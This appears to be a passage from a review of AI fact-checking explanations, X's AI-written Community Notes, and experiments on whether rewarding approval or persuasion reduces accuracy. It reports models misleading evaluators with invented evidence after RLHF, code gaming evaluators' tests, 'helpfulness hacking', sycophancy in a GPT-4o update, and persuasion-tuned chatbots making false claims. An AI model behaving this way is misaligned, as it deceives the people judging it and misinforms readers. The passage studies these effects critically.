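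The 5.7-point gain in ratings is indirect evidence that the reward does more than this. A better test would give the novice the explanation without any sentence that states the verdict. The human justifications in the PolitiFact dataset were similarly stripped of sentences containing the label. A developer could also give one novice the full explanation and another only the verdict, then compare their scores. Si and colleagues report neither test.

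The novice can also label a claim correctly without an explanation. The untrained Llama model has a macro-F1 of 56.3 when given none. With two labels, accuracy is never below macro-F1, so the model labels at least 56 per cent of the test claims correctly. For an easy claim, almost any explanation earns the reward. GRPO reduces this problem because a reward that all seven answers receive cancels out.

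Si and colleagues tested how much the choice of reader matters. When they replaced the novice with DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the explanation score fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a strong reader can ignore a bad explanation and still find the right answer, so the bad explanation earns a reward. With Qwen-2.5-7B, another weak model, the score was 88.4. They think a novice from a different model family may respond differently to the same style of writing.

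If two small language models differ this much as readers, a person may differ from both even more. The students' ratings suggest that people also like the explanations, but nobody tested whether people understand them. Testing this would mean giving people the document and the claim, with an explanation for one group and none for a control group, and comparing how many in each group reach the correct verdict.

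None of these tests measures whether people believe the explanation. The novice has no opinion to defend and is instructed to use the explanation, whereas a lifelong opponent of wind farms could understand it perfectly and still not believe it.

### REFLEX and the style of an explanation

A model may reach the right verdict but then contradict itself or confidently invent facts while explaining it. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *REFLEX*, blame this partly on a deceptive writing style and try to separate style from fact inside the model. They first fine-tune a model to give a verdict followed by an explanation, using human-written explanations as examples. Then they compare its verdicts on the training claims with those of the original model.

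They assume that fine-tuning improved the model's style of reasoning where it corrected a wrong verdict, and damaged its factual knowledge where it made a correct verdict wrong. For each group of cases, they train a simple classifier to tell the model's internal states in correct answers from those in wrong ones. This gives a direction in the space of internal states, called a steering vector. While the model writes, they push its states along whichever vector most increases the probability of correct verdicts. Finally, they cut passages whose states point strongly in the opposite direction, which they treat as stylistic noise.

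The division into style and fact rests on those two assumptions, and a changed verdict could have other causes. Some results do fit the division. Explanations steered with the "knowledge" vector scored as less misleading (1.58 against 1.90 on a scale where 1 is best), and those steered with the "style" vector scored as more informative (4.86 against 4.56 out of 5).

On RAW-FC, a set of claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, steering with REFLEX raised the macro-F1 of LLaMA-2-7B from 60.6 to 65.0, using vectors built from only 465 examples. L-Defense, an earlier method trained on 32,240 explanations written by ChatGPT, scored 61.2. But the test set has only 200 claims, so chance could account for a difference of four points. Most of the other choices of layer and strength that Kong and colleagues list changed the score by less than three points. With Qwen-3-8B, a newer model, steering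 added at most about one point on any of the three datasets.

Including explanations in the earlier fine-tuning stage had the larger effect. The table compares models trained on verdicts alone with models trained on verdicts and explanations. Only the AVeriTeC models received evidence.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2: verdict only | LLaMA-2: with explanation | Qwen-3: verdict only | Qwen-3: with explanation |
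|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-FC | 26.4 | 60.6 | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| LIAR-RAW | 37.2 | 43.1 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| AVeriTeC | 75.9 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 88.0 |

Explanations helped in every case. The 34-point gain is misleading, though. Guessing among RAW-FC's three labels would score about 33, so the verdict-only model had learned nothing useful. The other gains range from 2.5 to about 17 points.

ChatGPT rated explanations written before and after steering. On RAW-FC, misleadingness fell from 1.90 to 1.79 and readability rose from 4.55 to 4.80, while soundness barely changed. Ten students who rated explanations for 30 claims also preferred REFLEX to the earlier methods. But ChatGPT's instructions defined a misleading explanation as one inconsistent with the true label, so a model with more correct verdicts will usually get a better misleadingness score even if it explains them no better.

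REFLEX checks the Snopes and PolitiFact claims from the model's memory, without consulting sources. Kong and colleagues found that evidence often added noise, and leaving it out also saves time. But the model's memory does not cover events after its training, and its explanations give readers no source to check.

### Hin-DPO and factuality scores

Bansal, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Fragments to Facts*, trained models to judge and explain Hindi news. They used 10,000 articles from fact-checking sites, half about true stories and half about false ones. For each story, the preferred explanation came from a professional fact-checker and the rejected ones came from three language models. The fact-checkers often summarised a true story without saying it was true, so GPT-4o-mini rewrote those explanations to say so at least twice.

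The standard way to train directly on such pairs is DPO, short for direct preference optimisation. It increases log *r*w − log *r*l, where *r*w is the preferred text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, and *r*l is the same ratio for the rejected text. Hin-DPO changes this to

[(1 + *s*w) × log *r*w − max(0.01, *s*l) × log *r*l] / (*v* + ε)

Here *s*w and *s*l are the two texts' "Actuality" scores, the share of each text's main statements that GPT-4o-mini judges correct using web search. The "Finesse" score *v* measures how much the model's word probabilities vary when it answers the same question five times. A high *v* suggests that the model is unsure, so the pair counts for less. The term ε is learned during training.

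A preferred explanation gets a weight of 2 if it has no errors and 1 if nothing in it is correct, which makes sense. But among rejected explanations, the formula penalises the accurate ones most, although the stated aim was to penalise factually weak ones. Training pushes a rejected explanation down with a weight of 1 if all its statements are correct, but only 0.2 if a fifth of them are.

The results improved nevertheless. Three students rated 800 explanations from 0 to 5 for factual accuracy, reasoning, completeness and clarity, and the table gives the averages.

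| Training | Gemma2-9B: correct verdicts | Gemma2-9B: rating | Llama3.1-8B: correct verdicts | Llama3.1-8B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 3.29 | 72.9% | 3.07 |
| DPO | 77.8% | 3.92 | 76.4% | 3.87 |
| Hin-DPO | 80.6% | 4.12 | 81.2% | 4.23 |

Some of the improvement over DPO may have come from the order of the examples. Hin-DPO trained first on rejected explanations that were clearly unlike the human one, then on closer matches. For Llama, adding only this ordering to plain DPO raised the explanations' similarity to the human ones from 81.0 to 82.0, while the full method reached 84.7. Bansal and colleagues do not separate the effect of the ordering on verdicts from that of the rest of the method.

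The Actuality score is also unreliable. In a check of 400 statements, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judges 80 per cent of the time, but it passed 55 of the 170 statements that the judges had found incorrect, so many false explanations get too high a score.

### Real reasons or justification afterwards

An explanation can be true and support the verdict without being the reason the model chose that verdict. Kong and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from explanations that reflect the model's own reasoning. They do not try to measure the second kind, because they do not assume that language models genuinely reason. They call an explanation "faithful" if it is consistent with the verdict and with itself.

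REFLEX writes its verdict before its explanation, so the written explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. Training on explanations still improved the verdicts, presumably because it changed what the model computes before writing. In the model by Atanasova and colleagues, the verdict and the explanation come from separate output layers, and the verdict need not depend on the sentences chosen for the explanation. E-BART's greater coherence shows that its verdict and explanation agree, but they could also agree if the model picked a verdict and then wrote an explanation to match.

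Hin-DPO's training seems especially likely to produce justifications after the fact. The model sees only the opening paragraph of an article, which reports the news without checking it. The preferred explanation comes from a fact-checker who may have traced a video or compared sources. A model that imitates such explanations could learn to describe checks that nobody carried out for the claim it is judging.

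FaithLens writes its chain of thought first, then the explanation and then the verdict, so the explanation could affect the verdict. To test how much each text helps, Si and colleagues fine-tuned models without reinforcement learning. The verdict score was 82.6 with both texts, 81.2 with only the chain of thought, and 75.8 with only the explanation. The chain of thought apparently helps the verdict more, but GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's chain of thought only 75.5 as an explanation, against 90.4 for the text written for readers. Even the chain of thought may leave out what decided the verdict.

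Larger models show a similar pattern. When Si and colleagues asked them to add an explanation for readers before the verdict, GPT-4o's score went from 76.1 to 75.7 and o1's from 76.8 to 76.9. This is what we would expect if the models had reached a verdict before they began to explain it.

For a more direct test, a developer could replace FaithLens's explanation with one that supports the opposite verdict and let the model continue. If the verdict stayed the same, the explanation had little influence on it. The developer could also remove the evidence that an explanation cites. Suppose a model rejects the windmill claim because it contains the word "never", which is common in false claims, and then correctly explains that the claim misquotes its source. That fact-check is correct, but the same habit would lead the model to reject a true claim containing "never" and write an equally fluent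 explanation. Removing the original quotation from the evidence would reveal the habit, because the verdict should then change to "not enough information" but would probably stay "false".

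## What happens when fact-checks are optimised for community ratings?

Models such as FaithLens learn from labelled claims. Community Notes offers a much larger signal, with tens of millions of ratings, and AI writers have competed for those ratings on the live platform since September 2025. Raters often approve of their notes, but the main evaluations of these notes measure ratings rather than factual accuracy.

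### Predicted ratings as a reward

Li, De and colleagues propose rewarding models based on predicted ratings, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). The Community Notes formula turns predicted ratings from various types of user into an expected bridging score, which is the reward. People still rate every finished note and decide which ones appear.

The following example uses a simplified formula to show which drafts such a reward favours. Each draft's score is the average of the two political sides' mean ratings, minus 0.5. The predicted ratings for the three drafts about the misquoted windmill claim are invented.

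| Draft | One side | Other side | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is false. Someone cut the quotation to mislead you." | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "The full quotation says a windmill on a good site repays its energy within three years." | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| "Experts disagree about how long a windmill takes to repay its energy." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

It seems right to prefer the second draft to the first, because the second is politer and tells the reader more. But the third draft gets the highest reward, even though it leaves out the misquotation and makes a claim the source doesn't support. Accuracy affects the reward only as far as raters notice and care about it.

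Li, De and colleagues expect both of the third draft's faults. The first is what they call "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write persuasive but wrong notes. Better models could make this worse, because they could assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim. The second is that all notes converge on one bland, inoffensive style. They suggest countering this by also rewarding drafts that try a new style or line of research. That would not help with accuracy, since a false note can be original too. To improve accuracy, they suggest giving raters more help, for example by having one AI model attack a note and another defend it while the rater judges.

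### Choosing among drafts with a simulated jury

A developer can also use predicted ratings without training the model that writes the notes, by generating many drafts and keeping the one with the best predicted ratings. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) tested this on posts where volunteers had proposed notes but none had yet reached Helpful status. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that combined some of the volunteers' notes.

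One post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One volunteer objected that Biden lacked the authority, and another linked to an article about his administration's plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The chosen draft, called a Supernote, made both points in neutral language.

A neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings predicted how each member of a randomly drawn jury would rate each draft. The network used the text of the post and the draft, plus two numbers representing each juror's leniency and viewpoint. The Community Notes algorithm combined the predicted ratings into a score for each draft, which was used to choose among them. Software rejected drafts that were argumentative or speculative, had broken or new links, or ran over 280 characters.

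De, Baxter and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft 61.5 per cent of the time. Using the jury to choose a draft therefore helped, but much of the advantage over the volunteers' notes probably came from combining those notes.

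The 100 posts also favoured the method, because De, Baxter and colleagues used only posts where the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status. When real people rated the same Supernotes, the average score was 0.32, against 0.24 for the existing notes. Some of the drop may be because each note had only about five ratings. But some drop is likely whenever drafts are chosen by their predicted scores, because the top draft is often one whose score was predicted too high. Training a model against the same predictor would probably make the problem worse.

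Accuracy comes mostly from the volunteers. The ban on new links stops the model from inventing a source, but the system doesn't check that a linked page supports the text, which De, Baxter and colleagues left to future work. In the Biden example, the Supernote cites a Supreme Court ruling on student loans as evidence that he could not cancel medical debt. The inference may be sound, but no part of the system tested it.

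### X's Community Writer

X now runs a system, the Community Writer, that combines training on community data with heavy selection. Miller and colleagues, who also run Community Notes, built it and have released its software. The system takes posts that users have flagged or asked about, and a first model drops those that seem unlikely to get a Helpful note.

Two language models research the remaining posts and write up to three drafts each. One is Grok 4.20, X's general model, working from detailed instructions. The other is CN Grok, a version trained further on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say this training uses what people previously found helpful, but they do not specify the reward, so it is unclear how closely the method follows RLCF. Both models can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or good sources are missing.

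The drafts then pass through a series of filters.

| Filter | What it tests | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimOpinion | Whether raters will find that the note addresses the claim without giving opinions | Past ratings and the reasons raters ticked |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Whether the note is likely to reach Helpful status | Community Notes data |
| Recent Context Rejector | Whether the note repeats a recent mistake | The writer's last 100 Helpful notes and last 100 rejected or deleted ones |
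| Screenshot Rejector | Whether the sources match the pictures or video in the post | Images of the post and of the linked pages |
| Deletion Model | Whether a published draft is failing | Ratings so far, grouped by the raters' viewpoint |

ClaimOpinion, a small language model, also picks the better drafts before the other filters run. After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw the note after only three ratings if it confidently predicts that the note will fail.

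In June 2026 the system wrote about 240,000 drafts and submitted some 40,000 of them. About 3,600 became Helpful notes, or one for every 66 drafts. Selection this strict can affect what the public sees almost as much as training does.

The Screenshot Rejector is the only filter that mainly compares a note with its sources, and it handles only posts with pictures or video. The Helpfulness Rejector can search the web, but X trained it to predict ratings. The accuracy of notes on text-only posts therefore depends mainly on the two writing models' research and on the human raters.

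The filters could also steer the system away from facts that people dispute. AI bots wrote 13 of the 51 notes that debunked the false rumour about the Los Angeles vote count, according to DiResta, and none of the 51 reached Helpful status. If an accurate note like these draws a few hostile ratings, the Deletion Model may withdraw it. The withdrawn note can then become one of the Recent Context Rejector's examples of mistakes, which may lead it to block similar accurate notes before they reach raters. Miller and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

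Learning from ratings can also improve a writer's judgement. For example, whether a joke needs correcting depends on how readers take it, which a writer can't learn by checking sources.

### The quota

X also rewards AI writers directly, by letting successful ones write more. Anyone can build such a writer, but it must first pass automatic tests on 50 notes. Nearly all its links must work, almost none of its notes may be abusive, and enough of them must do well on ClaimOpinion. There is no test of whether the notes are true. After that, the daily limit depends on the writer's hit rate:

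hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

The usual calculation covers 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a writer isn't penalised when few people saw a post.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

With a hit rate of 10 per cent, a writer that uses its full limit gets five more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones each day. At 20 per cent, the difference is 100. Human writers would be limited to about five notes a day under this rule, because their average record of 10.4 per cent Helpful and 9 per cent Not Helpful gives a hit rate of 1.4 per cent.

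The formula treats a false note that raters approve the same as a true one. It also discourages developers from working on partisan claims, because accurate notes that raters deadlock over can lower a writer's daily limit. Suppose a writer proposes 100 notes about scams, of which 20 reach Helpful status and none is rated Not Helpful. Its limit is 500 notes a day. It then adds 100 accurate notes about political disputes, and raters approve two and deadlock over the rest. Its hit rate falls to 11 per cent and its limit to 80 notes a day.

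### What the Community Writer achieved

Miller and colleagues measured four weeks in June 2026, during which they left the system unchanged.

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Helpful notes | 52% |
| Views of Helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

These are large gains in coverage. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI writers. The Community Writer was also fast. When someone else had also proposed a note on a post, it had posted the first surviving note 60 per cent of the time. It uses few ratings partly because it deletes weak notes early, which saves the volunteers' time but also hides failures from later raters.

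CN Grok's individual notes are not unusually popular. About 9 per cent reach Helpful status once deleted notes are counted, according to DiResta (2026), written with two editors of Indicator and published in *Briefing*. Other leading AI writers do about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers do better. Scale seems to matter more. X can afford to produce tens of thousands of drafts, and its staff can use Grok and search X's posts for free, while outsiders must pay for access. X also prohibits developers from using its content to fine-tune a foundation model, so few outsiders could build their own CN Grok.

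Miller and colleagues report only ratings, statuses, views and times as outcomes. They did not have anyone check a sample of notes against the evidence. For accuracy they cite the *JAMA* study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, but those notes were written before X admitted AI writers. Outsiders can recount the ratings because the data are public, but checking accuracy would require reviewers from outside X who did not know which notes came from the Community Writer.

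Any blind spot that CN Grok shares with raters matters more now that one operator writes so many notes, because the same error could appear under many posts. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* described power passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By October it was clear that X itself wrote most of the AI notes. DiResta and the two editors report that X's six accounts wrote more than 90 per cent of AI notes in September and 55 per cent of all Helpful notes.

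A note can do harm even if raters don't approve it. In October 2025, one of the most productive AI writers wrongly claimed that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never reached Helpful status, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts. The quota formula would count this note the same as a true one that raters didn't approve. Only a check before submission could have prevented the damage.

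### A writer that did not learn from ratings

An AI writer can please raters without being trained on their ratings. Li and Bakker ran one on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. Both models worked from instructions, with no training on Community Notes. Ratings were used only at the end, when ClaimOpinion screened the finished notes. GPT-5-mini wrote no note for 29 per cent of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7 per cent because there was too little evidence.

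The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. They grouped raters by viewpoint and used a statistical model that accounts for differences between notes and between raters. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters both rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters rated them only 0.01 higher.

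Simple averages put the AI notes ahead in all three groups, which supports the claim of appeal across the political spectrum. But the version of the model that treats viewpoint as a continuous number gives the advantage as

0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

where *f* is the rater's viewpoint, negative on the left and positive on the right. At *f* = −0.5 the advantage is 0.10, at +0.5 it is 0.01, and beyond about +0.55 it turns negative. Strongly right-leaning raters apparently liked the AI notes less than the human ones.

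Only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human notes. This is probably mainly because the AI notes came later and had fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties and the AI note was rated higher in 54 per cent of the rest, a small but real advantage.

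Raters can tick reasons for their ratings. The table shows how often they chose some of these reasons, averaged over posts with both kinds of note.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Among favourable ratings* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among unfavourable ratings* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
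| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters thought the AI notes were better sourced and more neutral. The notes did not differ significantly on "incorrect", the reason closest to accuracy. AI notes had fewer unfavourable ratings, so they may have drawn slightly fewer complaints of error overall, but those complaints are raters' opinions that nobody checked.

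The AI notes' apparent advantage in sourcing is partly real, since they cited outlets with somewhat better reputations for factual reporting than the human notes did (3.48 against 3.21 on a five-point scale), although many links, especially to social media, had no score. A page from a reputable outlet may still not support the note, as the link to the American Heart Association showed. The AI notes were also longer and harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level compared with seventh grade for the human notes. Raters did not complain about this, so a developer who looked only at approval would have little reason to fix it.

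The extra "not needed" complaints often came from the writer taking posts too literally and correcting jokes, satire and personal opinions. It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and showed no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

### Why comparisons with human writers disagree

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, reports much more favourable results. It covers 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. The table compares its Helpful rates with those of Li and Bakker.

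| | AI notes | Human notes | Human notes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | All posts |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Only posts that the AI writer had chosen |

The human rate is twice as high in the second row. The periods differ, but the choice of posts probably explains much of the gap. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, where any note has a better chance. Human volunteers also write about obscure posts, where few people will rate the note.

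R Street also calculated the success rate among notes with a final verdict, which was 88.8 per cent for AI and 68.5 per cent for humans. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's figures gives 92 and 81 per cent. So raters seem less likely to reject AI notes even on the same posts, but the difference is about half as large as in R Street's figures.

This measure excludes every note that divided raters. R Street still uses it to estimate that 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would yield 6,193 more Helpful notes if enough people rated them. That is surely too optimistic, because AI notes can also divide raters, and about four in five human notes with enough ratings or a final status remain undecided.

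In R Street's data, raters ticked "not needed" in 50.6 per cent of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4 per cent for human notes. Some of the rejected notes were accurate. One correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. A model trained on ratings could learn not to add notes to such posts, with no loss to readers.

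### Letting raters ask for changes

A low rating shows that people dislike a note but not how to improve it. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts at the request of an experienced contributor and revises after raters suggest changes. The system automatically discards drafts that a language model scores as probably inaccurate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, covering 10,600 posts.

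Revision raised the helpfulness scores of collaborative notes, and those with seven or more versions improved most. Yet only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, half the number normally needed for Helpful status. Ratings also start again with each new version, and only 41 per cent of people who rated the first version rated the second. The collaborative notes may still be worth having, since 76.5 per cent of the posts had no other kind of note.

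Grok most often adopted criticisms of sources (38 per cent) and edits to the wording (31 per cent). It adopted only about 1 per cent of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgement. That looks like a sensible preference for evidence over opinion.

The effect on ratings was less selective. De, Slaughter and colleagues examined 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Suggestions that challenged the previous draft's main claim raised the score by about 0.085, and suggestions about formatting raised it by almost as much, 0.081. Including a link or anything else that a reader could verify made no significant difference. The estimates are rough because there were so few revisions. Still, training a model to achieve these increases would reward tidying a note's layout about as much as correcting its central claim.

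## Does rewarding approval or persuasion make a model less accurate?

Rewarding approval or persuasion made models less accurate in most experiments, but the size of the effect varied widely. When software chose political chatbots' replies for persuasiveness, the share of accurate claims fell by about two percentage points. Small models trained to convince a simulated juror ended up inventing more than four times as much evidence. The effect of rewarding approval is less certain, because the best-known experiment has serious errors in its code.

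### Answers that win approval

The published ratings of X's AI notes can't show whether training on ratings makes a model less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another small model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

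For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial run.

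| Task and reward | Outputs judged correct | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely rose. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They earned a bonus for correct judgements and spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models', so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. Because they were judging correctness, "approval" in this experiment means that they believed an answer.

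Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, yet evaluators could easily find its error because the code was clearer.

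In a follow-up on 160 of the 250 questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward gave no incentive for better explanations, which were mostly unconvincing and left evaluators hesitant to believe even correct answers. The approval reward, by contrast, had produced convincing mistakes. On the programming task, the accuracy reward made evaluators more confident and better at telling right from wrong. People can partly judge a program by running it, but few readers will repeat the research behind a fact-check, so fact-checking is more like the reading task.

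In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code behind these numbers and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and its reward very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead.

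The follow-up may have the same faults. The bugs don't invalidate the findings about the evaluators, though. People who had three minutes and the source text accepted wrong answers far more often when the model argued well for them. A reward based on such judgements will therefore contain errors that a model could exploit, although this experiment can't show how readily ordinary training leads a model to do so.

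### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A commercial example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

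A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

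Adding a new reward can make a model favor flattery over honesty even if the existing rewards don't change. Suppose the existing rewards together score an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight above 0.4, the flattering answer gets the higher total score. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used.

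OpenAI had no test for flattery before the launch. Its other automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But that trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so it partly measured what the model had just been trained to maximize. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis, not the result of an experiment. The company called it an early assessment and gave no figures for accuracy. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. There is other support for the idea that users reward flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in which participants preferred flattering models even when they gave bad advice.

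### What a warm tone does to the facts

A friendly tone is an obvious way to win approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether tone alone affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

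The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9. It also depended on what the user wrote besides the question.

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
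| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so the small differences among the last three mean little. The gap between them and the first matters more, because it shows that a warm model does worst when a correct answer would contradict or disappoint the user.

This is good evidence that training for warmth caused the extra errors. Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7 percentage points higher after adjusting for length. However, the researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 replies that GPT-4o rewrote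 with the originals, so it may have softened some facts along with the tone.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the damage, so a developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the new tone was harmless. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, and all five did about as well on school mathematics.

The experiment shows the effect of a warm style that people may approve of, but it did not reward the models for approval. The result is worrying for fact-checking chatbots because people who ask about a rumour often half believe it, which is close to the condition in which the user holds a wrong belief. The risk is probably smaller on Community Notes. Raters there favour neutral language, which is closer to the cold style, so training on their ratings may do little to make a model warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that rewarding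 warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, might preserve both, but they leave the question open.

### Persuading people about politics

The effect of rewarding persuasion needs to be tested separately from the effect of rewarding approval. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models before rating it again. The model argued for a stance the researchers had set. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

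A language model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. That is high enough to compare averages but not to rely on individual scores.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to make a model more persuasive. For the first, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. For the second, they fine-tuned the chatbot on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table gives the effects on two versions of Llama 3.1 that had otherwise been trained only for ordinary chat.

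| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so the methods caused these effects. The reward model did reduce accuracy, but only slightly. As in the Supernotes experiment, the predictions were used only to choose among drafts, and training the chatbot on them could do more harm.

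The gain from fine-tuning is surprising because the examples were chosen only for their persuasiveness. Many of them came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have improved by imitating a stronger model.

Some chatbots used both methods. In this design, if the groups are of similar size, the two effects add up to the difference between a chatbot with both methods and one with neither. By that calculation, the combination is about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than the plain version. Choosing replies for persuasion lowered accuracy, but a better starting model raised it by more, so a developer could see both measures improve and never notice the loss.

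The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Instructing models to use plenty of facts and evidence made them more persuasive than instructing them to appeal to values or tell personal stories, but it made the strongest models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

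Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive. These contained 22.1 factual claims on average, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conversations. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 overall.

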